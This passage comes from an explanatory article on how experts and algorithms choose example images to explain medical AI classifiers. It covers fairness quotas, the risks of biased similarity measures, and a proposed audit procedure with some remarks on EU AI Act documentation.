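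Someone still has to decide the size of each quota. If ten of the 1,000 melanomas in an archive are on dark skin, their proportional share of four pictures is 0.04, which rounds to zero. A hospital that wants one of the four to show dark skin must over-represent the group, and the caption should say so. Otherwise, users who treat the pictures as a random sample will think a quarter of melanomas occur on dark skin.

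The same method can set a quota for cases that the model gets wrong, which would also counter narrative bias by showing confident mistakes.

### What quotas cost

A quota can make the overall fit worse because it rules out some sets. If the case at 3 were the only member of its group and the quota required it, the best total distance for two exemplars would rise from 5 to 7. If the only member were the case at 10, the total would stay at 5, since the cases at 1 and 10 are already one of the best pairs.

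Quotas seem to worsen the fit only slightly on real data. *Fair Clustering for Data Summarization* (Gadekar, Gionis and Thejaswi, 2024) summarised eight public datasets with 10 or 20 exemplars, half from each of two groups. The largest distance never rose by more than about 4% with quotas, and with 10 exemplars it fell slightly in five of the eight datasets. A quota can't improve the best possible fit, so these falls must come from the algorithms, which find good sets but not always the best. The smaller group made up about 30% or more of the candidates in every dataset, so the results may not apply to a group as rare as dark-skinned melanoma patients in most archives.

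Quotas also make the search harder. Without them, a fast algorithm can guarantee a largest distance at most twice the best possible. Thejaswi (2026), in *On the Hardness of Approximation of the Fair k-Center Problem*, proved that with quotas, even for two groups, no fast algorithm can guarantee less than three times the best possible unless P = NP, which is widely conjectured to be false. Here "the best possible" means the best set that meets the quotas, so the result doesn't mean that quotas make the fit 50% worse. The limit hardly matters for a small pool, because a computer can check every set. For example, there are about 65 million ways to pick four cases out of 200.

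Archives also change over time. *Improved Streaming Algorithm for Fair k-Center Clustering* (2025) deals with cases that arrive one at a time, where a program must immediately keep or discard each one. *Fair Center Clustering in Sliding Windows* (2025) summarises only the most recent cases, so the set can change as a clinic's patients change.

### Why a quota doesn't secure good examples

A group can meet its quota with an exemplar that represents it poorly. Suppose the melanomas at 0, 9 and 10 are on dark skin, and the quota requires one exemplar from each group. Exemplars at 0 and 2 meet this quota, but the patients with dark skin are then an average of 5 units from their nearest exemplar. Exemplars at 2 and 9 also meet it and reduce that average to 1 unit. The average for patients with light skin is the same with either pair.

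Quota algorithms can make such poor choices. If the algorithms of Kleindessner and colleagues and of Gadekar and colleagues still have places to fill for a group at the end, they fill them with arbitrary members of that group. This doesn't break their guarantees, which concern only the case farthest from any exemplar, but the arbitrary pictures may be poor examples to show a patient.

Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020), in *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*, instead measure fairness by the average distance from each group's members to their nearest exemplar. They choose the set that makes the largest of these averages as small as possible. In the example above, 2 and 9 are a better choice than 0 and 2 under this rule. A simple approximation is to weight each case by one divided by the size of its group, so that ten dark-skinned patients count as much in total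 as 990 light-skinned ones.

Some groups are harder to represent because their members vary more. Abbasi and colleagues therefore offer another measure, which divides a group's total distance by the lowest total possible if every exemplar were chosen for that group alone. They argue that a set usually can't equalise both measures across groups, so someone must decide which kind of fairness matters more.

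Neither measure requires the nearest exemplar to belong to the patient's own group. A hospital that wants dark-skinned patients to see a relevant picture on dark skin needs both a quota and a distance measure. It also needs to know each patient's skin type, which few skin-image datasets record.

People also belong to several groups at once. A young patient with dark skin and an old patient with light skin can satisfy quotas for both age and skin tone, even though the set contains no old patient with dark skin. A quota for that combination would solve this, but each extra combination takes up space on the screen for another example.

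### Keeping experts involved

An algorithm can't tell whether a picture shows a rare disease or a thumb over the lens, so experts still need to check the pictures it selects. It is hard to use their knowledge without letting their preferences decide what users see. One solution is to have the algorithm propose a set and ask experts to label each case, for example as "typical", "rare but real" or "the model may be responding to the ink". Experts can delete a case only if they record a reason.

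Acceptable reasons for excluding an image might include that it is unreadable, the diagnosis was wrong or the patient withdrew consent. If an expert considers an image "not a good example of melanoma", it should be kept and labelled as such, since the radiologist in the earlier example hid the scanner marks by making that kind of judgement.

When experts remove a picture, the program should still count that case when it measures the fit. Gadekar and colleagues provide a model for this, in which exemplars must come from a permitted list but every case still needs an exemplar nearby. Suppose an expert rejects the pictures at 9 and 10 because both are blurred. If the program deletes those cases, the best total distance falls from 5 to 2, and the set looks better. If it keeps the cases but doesn't show their pictures, the best total rises to 15, which shows that the hospital needs new pictures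 of that kind.

Experts can also insist on including a case. Kleindessner and colleagues' method lets users fix some exemplars in advance, then chooses the others to represent the cases those leave out. If a dermatologist insisted on an extreme melanoma at 10, facility location would add the case at 1 or 2.

Experts with different jobs are likely to notice different things, as the landscapers and maintenance workers did with trees. A hospital could ask a surgeon, a dermatologist who screens healthy people, and an engineer who knows the scanners to label the set independently. Requiring them to agree unanimously would remove the borderline cases, so the hospital should record their disagreements instead. No study appears to have tested this whole procedure, and it would take more of the experts' time than choosing four pictures.

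### Letting clinicians adjust the search

For explanations based on similar cases, clinicians can say which kind of similarity matters. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, a tool that retrieves similar images for pathologists, who often want to ignore one feature of a tissue image and concentrate on another. Pathologists can adjust the search in three ways:

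- They can crop the image to a region, such as one gland, and search with that region alone.
- They can mark some of the results as good examples. The tool averages the lists of numbers that represent them and searches again from the average.
- They can move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands". The tool then shifts the search in that concept's direction, which it learns from labelled examples as TCAV does.

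Cai and colleagues divided the work of testing these tools among several pathologists. For the good-examples tool, one selected the images, another used sliders to adjust the searches, and two more rated the results without knowing which searches had been adjusted. They rated how strongly the desired concept appeared on a seven-point scale, and the sliders raised the average from 2.6 to 5.4.

Twelve pathologists then used SMILY and an ordinary search tool to assess prostate images. They rated SMILY's results as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and trusted SMILY more. The accuracy of their diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two tools, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

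This makes SMILY promising as a search tool, but it is weaker evidence about explanations because SMILY measured similarity with a general-purpose network and there was no classifier to explain. If a doctor adjusts what counts as similar, the results match the doctor's interests, and they may differ from the cases that the classifier treats as similar. A doctor who already suspects a diagnosis could also move the sliders until the results support it. An explanation tool could limit both problems by showing the unadjusted results alongside the adjusted ones.

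### If the measure of similarity is biased

All of these objectives rely on distances, which may be wrong. Suppose a network has learned from very few pictures of dark skin and gives all melanomas on dark skin nearly the same list of numbers. One exemplar would then appear to represent all of them, however different they look to a dermatologist. The program would report an excellent fit and show no other melanomas on dark skin.

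Leaving skin tone out of the calculation would not solve this. *Fair Center Clustering in Sliding Windows* notes that other features can reveal which group someone belongs to, and that the features themselves may disadvantage a group. SMILY's sliders had a related fault. A pathologist tried to identify a slider's concept from its results without knowing its name, and the "fused glands" results also suggested three other concepts.

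Quotas offer some protection because they depend on group labels instead of distances. To check the distances, a hospital can ask clinicians to group a sample of cases by similarity and compare their groups with the network's. It can also run the selection with two different networks. Cases that appear in only one of the two sets are worth reviewing, because another exemplar already represents them according to one network's distances but not the other's.

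### If unusual cases confuse people

A more representative set contains stranger pictures, which users may find hard to interpret. In the pilot study of MMD-critic, people took about a third longer per question when they saw criticisms as well as prototypes. Participants in Müller's railway study rated varied examples lower than nearly identical ones.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give representativeness. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) argues that examples for non-experts should be clear and representative of their class, even if other cases are closer to the one being explained. But it cites earlier research in which cases near the boundary between classes were often more informative than the nearest cases.

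Hiding the unusual cases would make the examples unrepresentative again. A screen can instead show the prototypes first and the criticisms in a separate row, with a caption such as "real melanomas that look different from those above". Experts should check that row especially carefully, because mislabelled and faulty images differ from the rest of the data and so tend to be selected as criticisms.

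## How can a curated set be audited?

Labelling the unusual pictures makes a set easier to read, but it takes an audit to find out whether the set misleads people about the model. The auditor should preferably be someone who didn't choose the pictures. The five steps below are a proposal based on separate findings, and no study appears to have tested them together.

### Record who chose what

The auditor first needs to know who chose the exemplars, what that person's job is, which pool the exemplars came from, what the expert's purpose was, and which cases the expert rejected and why. The purpose matters because an expert would choose different cases to illustrate a disease than to find the model's faults.

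The rejected cases are the easiest part of the record to lose. In the earlier scanner-mark example, the approved prototypes don't show the classifier's fault, but a list of the ones the radiologist rejected would show it immediately. In the lecture slides *Explainable AI*, Karolczak describes a colleague who looked at a model's feature-importance scores and said the team needed a better model. A week later he saw scores for the same model from a different method, called them perfect and wanted to go ahead. A file with only the approved scores would have hidden his first reaction. This is one anecdote about scores rather than examples, but a hospital could just as easily try several sets of pictures and keep the one that looks right.

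Experts can record only what they know about their own choices. The tree experts preferred tall species but never said that height served a purpose. A dermatologist may honestly write that they chose "typical cases" and still favour large lesions, so the auditor also has to examine the pictures.

### Compare the set with the patients

The natural baseline for the curated set is the patients on whom the hospital will use the classifier. The auditor can compare the two by patient group, case difficulty (such as how often dermatologists disagree) and how often the model is right. The last comparison requires running the model on the whole pool.

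Suppose an archive of 1,000 melanomas matches those patients, and a dermatologist has picked ten pictures from it:

| Kind of case | Share of the archive | Number among the ten pictures | Chance that a random set has so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| On dark skin | 10% | 0 | 35% |
| Hard to diagnose | 30% | 1 | 15% |
| Missed by the classifier | 20% | 0 | 11% |

None of these counts would be surprising in a random set, although the set looks biased in all three respects. If a group makes up 10% of cases, ten random draws all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. It takes 29 draws to have at least a 95% chance of including the group, because the chance of missing it is 5.2% after 28 draws and 4.7% after 29. For a group that makes up 1% of cases, it takes 299. The probabilities in the three rows can't be multiplied to find the chance of all three counts occurring together, because the classifier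 probably errs more often on hard cases.

Finding the group in the set is equally weak evidence that the expert chose without bias. An expert who is a quarter as likely to pick a case on dark skin as one on light skin would still include at least one dark-skin case in 24% of ten-case sets.

Counting therefore works only on something larger than the set, such as the pool, where the auditor can count all 1,000 cases. To test the selection rule, the auditor can give the dermatologist 30 random batches of 100 cases and ask for four pictures from each. Random picking would produce about 12 pictures of dark skin among the 120. If the dermatologist picks only three pictures of dark skin, chance is a poor explanation, because random picking would produce three or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. A hospital that already displays sets for many diseases could count across all of them instead. That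 might be more revealing, because experts who know they are being audited may choose more carefully than usual.

Many archives don't record which group a patient belongs to. Researchers sometimes predict it from other features, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that these predictions can lead to different conclusions than the true labels would. It may be safer to have people label a random sample of a few hundred cases than to rely on a program's guesses for thousands.

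### What research says about prototypes and demographic groups

The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that researchers have studied whether prototypes and criticisms represent all demographic groups. The only paper it cites for this, *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022), instead describes a way to retrain a model with new weights on its training cases, so that its rates of correct positive and negative results become similar across groups. *FairIF* also examines which training cases receive new weights, but this analysis concerns each case's influence on the model, not who appears among its prototypes.

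The survey cites Kim, Khanna and Koyejo for its warning about prototypes drawn mostly from a majority group. Their pilot study of MMD-critic used photographs of animals, so it provides no evidence about demographic groups. The warning is plausible, but it should count as an argument rather than a finding.

A study that the survey doesn't cite for this point did take the measurement. Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, trained two prototype-based models on a collection of about 20,000 faces with labels for sex and race. One was a standard design. In the other, they replaced the training objective meant to keep the prototypes of each class varied with a new one that pushed them farther apart. The prototypes were generated images, so the researchers gave each one the race of the most similar real face in the test set. They then calculated

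H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of prototypes matched to race i. H is 0 if every prototype matches the same race, and it is highest if all races have equal shares.

H was 1.43 with the new objective and 1.26 with the standard design. Accuracy for Black women rose from 91.7% to 94.9% and accuracy for White men fell from 96.4% to 95.2%, so the gap shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 0.3. This doesn't prove that more varied prototypes narrowed the gap, because the new objective changed how the whole model learned.

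This measure gives higher scores to sets that represent racial groups equally, whatever the population looks like. A set that matched a clinic's patients would score badly if most of them were White. Kjærsgaard and colleagues point out that pushing prototypes apart produces visual variety, which may have little to do with race. Backgrounds and poses can differ more between pictures than skin tone does, so the researchers used cropped and aligned faces. No expert chose any of these prototypes, so the study doesn't estimate how experts affect representation.

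### Measure coverage and distance

A set can include exemplars from every group and still leave many patients without a similar one. An auditor can detect this by calculating coverage, the share of cases close to at least one exemplar, separately for each group.

How well a set covers its class depends on how coverage is defined. Kjærsgaard and colleagues took the 100 cases nearest to each prototype, drew an outline around them all and measured how much of the class's space it enclosed. For pictures of bags, plotted in two dimensions, the outline enclosed 77% with their new objective and 33% with the standard design. But a few extreme cases can produce a large outline. In the archive of six melanomas measuring 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, exemplars at 0 and 10 span the entire range, but the case at 3 is 3 units from the nearest exemplar. Exemplars at 1 and 9 span only 80% of the range, yet every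 case is within 2 units of an exemplar.

A curated set can also cover less than its number of exemplars suggests, because some may be duplicates. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) reports that 63 of 9,000 same-class prototype pairs in one model were identical. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) measures how much prototypes of the same class differ by averaging the distances between them. An average can hide a few duplicates, so an auditor should also list the smallest distances.

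The auditor can also compare the whole set with the population, using a measure such as maximum mean discrepancy. Any ten pictures differ somewhat from the full archive of 1,000, so the auditor needs a baseline, which a program can provide by drawing 1,000 random sets of ten and calculating the discrepancy for each. If the curated set is farther from the archive than 990 of the random sets, the expert's selection rule is a more likely explanation than chance. This test uses every feature that the similarity measure takes into account, so it can reveal a preference for a feature that nobody thought to count.

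The score inherits any fault in the measure it is based on, such as a network's failure to tell melanomas on dark skin apart. Even a good score doesn't show that the model is sound. Trinity College Dublin's *Evaluating Prototype Explanations in Machine Learning*, a description of a student project, notes that prototypes can closely reflect a model that has learned spurious patterns from biased data.

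An auditor also cannot infer from the exemplars everything the pool contains. *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* (2023) explains that learned prototypes only approximate a dataset's contents, so a concept missing from them may still be in the data. If no exemplar shows melanoma under a nail, someone has to search the pool to find out whether it contains any such cases.

### Swap in other sets

The next step is to keep the model fixed, replace the curated set with sets chosen by other experts and sets drawn at random, and see whether the explanation changes. All the sets should come from the same pool and be the same size.

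Some difference between sets of examples is inevitable, even without bias. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* shows this with photographs of female students from American high-school yearbooks of the 1990s. The researchers drew two random samples of 250 photographs and had a program choose exemplars for each. The two sets of exemplars had no photograph in common, and it was hard to tell by eye that they represented the same population. An auditor who compared one expert's set with one random set could easily mistake such a difference for bias.

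An auditor can compare several expert-chosen sets with several random ones. Suppose the auditor uses TCAV to test whether a classifier responds to redness. Ten random sets of pictures showing redness give scores between 0.55 and 0.75, and sets from five dermatologists give scores between 0.35 and 0.45. If the dermatologists' sets were no different from random ones, the chance that all five would score below all ten would be 1 in 3,003. The dermatologists' choices have therefore changed the explanation. If their sets had scored between 0.5 and 0.8, the auditor would have had no reason to conclude this.

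The random sets are essential because experts can share a bias. Five dermatologists who learned from the same textbook might pick similar pictures and get nearly identical scores. If the auditor compared those scores only with one another, they would look reliable.

For a prototype-based model, the auditor should also refit the last step with each set and compare the predictions. In a post-hoc display, changing the set doesn't affect the predictions, so the auditor compares the pictures themselves or the conclusions people draw from them.

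*Explaining Data Changes with Prototypes* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) proposes three measures of how a set of prototypes changes when the data change: mean minimal distance, mean centroid displacement and prototype reassignment impact. All three worked well in the paper's experiments with artificial data. Nobody seems to have used them to compare the sets that different experts choose, but they could be used that way, and it makes sense to use more than one. For example, if one expert chooses exemplars at 1 and 9 and another chooses exemplars at 0 and 10, both sets have their centre at 5, so a measure based only on centres would find no difference. But the distance from each exemplar to the nearest one in the other set is 1.

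The yearbook paper instead describes both samples with the same exemplars and lets only their weights differ. An auditor could adapt this by having a program choose 20 reference pictures from the archive, then matching every picture in the experts' sets to the nearest one. If 40% of the experts' pictures but only 5% of the archive's match a reference picture of a large, dark lesion, the auditor has found the bias and can describe it in words.

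*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) similarly compares two datasets by looking at the cases around the same prototypes in each. An analyst with domain knowledge can choose those prototypes by hand. In an audit of experts' choices, a program should choose them instead, because an analyst would bring back the kind of judgement being audited.

A swap test can show that the choice of examples affects the explanation, but not which explanation is right. It also can't detect a gap in the pool, because every set drawn from that pool will have the same gap.

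### Ask people to predict the model

The most direct way to test whether a curated set misleads people is to have them predict the model's answers on new cases after seeing it. One group should see the curated set, another random sets, and a third no examples.

The auditor must report results separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, because a good overall score can hide a failure to predict the model's mistakes. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 40 of 200 test cases. A dermatologist who diagnoses every case correctly, and assumes the classifier does too, will predict 80% of its answers but none of its mistakes. Participants without explanations showed a milder version of this pattern in the Bayesian Teaching experiment.

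If people who saw the curated set predict the model's mistakes less accurately than people who saw no examples, the set is doing harm, even if it looks representative. The auditor should also ask participants how often they think the model is wrong, overall and for particular groups. These questions should come before the test cases, because the test may need to include extra mistakes to have enough to analyze, and participants who see them might overestimate how often the model is usually wrong.

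The survey of explanation fairness ends its own six-step audit with a different human test. Researchers would ask people from the affected groups to identify the main reason for a decision, and would check whether they know how to contest it and think it fair. Someone could answer these questions well about one decision and still not know when the model fails. The survey recommends this test only for high-stakes decisions. Apart from an initial check on the fairness of the model's outcomes, the audit's automated steps deal with feature scores and counterfactuals, so an auditor can't apply them to curated examples without adapting them.

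The results of a prediction test apply only to the kinds of people and cases it included. Dermatologists may pass the test with a set of examples that misleads patients. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 will probably not appear among 200 test cases.

### Who should draw the sample?

The errors discussed so far were unintentional, but a developer can also deliberately select a sample that makes an unfair model look fair and still passes simple checks. The auditor should therefore draw the sample instead of the developer, using a rule fixed beforehand.

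The developer could supply a numbered list of every case in the pool. Before seeing any pictures, the auditor would write down how many cases to draw, which groups to compare, which reasons justify excluding a case and what result would count as a failure. The auditor would then draw case numbers at random. A random draw can't include cases missing from the list, so the auditor should check the list against an independent record, such as the pathology laboratory's count of melanomas over the same years.

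Even if a curated set passes every step, that doesn't certify the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that a system can pass every audit of its post-hoc explanations and still be deeply unfair. The paper is more confident about this than its support warrants, because it gives contradictory accounts of the theorem it relies on. According to the introduction, the theorem proves that such explanations can't reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones, but according to a later section, it proves that most of them can. For displays of examples, the conclusion holds without any theorem, because replacing the pictures in a post-hoc display doesn't change any of the model's predictions. To find out how the model treats different groups, the auditor has to test its predictions on a random sample of cases.

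### Telling users the selection rule

Some sets, such as a teacher's set of unusually clear melanomas, are biased for good reasons. The hospital can keep such a set and tell users how the expert chose it. In the experiment with red and blue balls, knowing the exact rule helped students far more than a general warning did. A caption such as "examples may not be representative" would therefore probably help very little.

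A more useful caption might read: "A dermatologist chose these four melanomas because they show every warning sign. Most melanomas show fewer. The classifier misses one melanoma in five, and none of those are shown here." This caption gives the selection rule, the direction of the bias and the miss rate, which is the missing fact users are most likely to guess wrong.

Experts may not be able to supply such a caption, because they don't always know what rule they use to choose examples. The auditor can estimate the rule from the 30 batches. If the dermatologist's choices are 3 millimetres larger on average than the batches they came from, the auditor can add that to the caption, whether or not the dermatologist intended it.

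Even accurate disclosure has limits. Enke's participants knew the rule but did better when the screen also filled in the hidden numbers, so showing a few omitted cases beside the chosen ones may work better than describing what was omitted. No published study appears to have tested either remedy with example-based explanations of AI, so a hospital should include its caption in the prediction test to check whether it works.

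### Does the law require a record?

No current law or documentation standard appears to explicitly require developers to record how they chose explanatory examples, though the EU's AI Act comes close. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists the technical documentation the Act requires for high-risk AI systems. It covers the training data, including how the developer "obtained and selected", labelled and cleaned them. It also covers the technical measures that help organisations using a system to interpret its output.

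Neither item mentions explanatory examples. If the exemplars are training cases, the documentation should explain how they got into the training data, but it doesn't have to explain why an expert chose four of them to display. A regulator might argue that a display of examples is a measure for interpreting output, so the developer must describe it. Even then, the wording wouldn't require the developer to say who chose the examples or which ones they rejected.

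These duties also do not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for the standalone high-risk systems listed in Annex III moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act will take effect.

A hospital can make a record of how the examples were chosen a condition of buying the system, even if the law doesn't require one. It can ask the supplier for the name and job of whoever chose the examples, the pool they searched, the instructions they followed and the cases they rejected.
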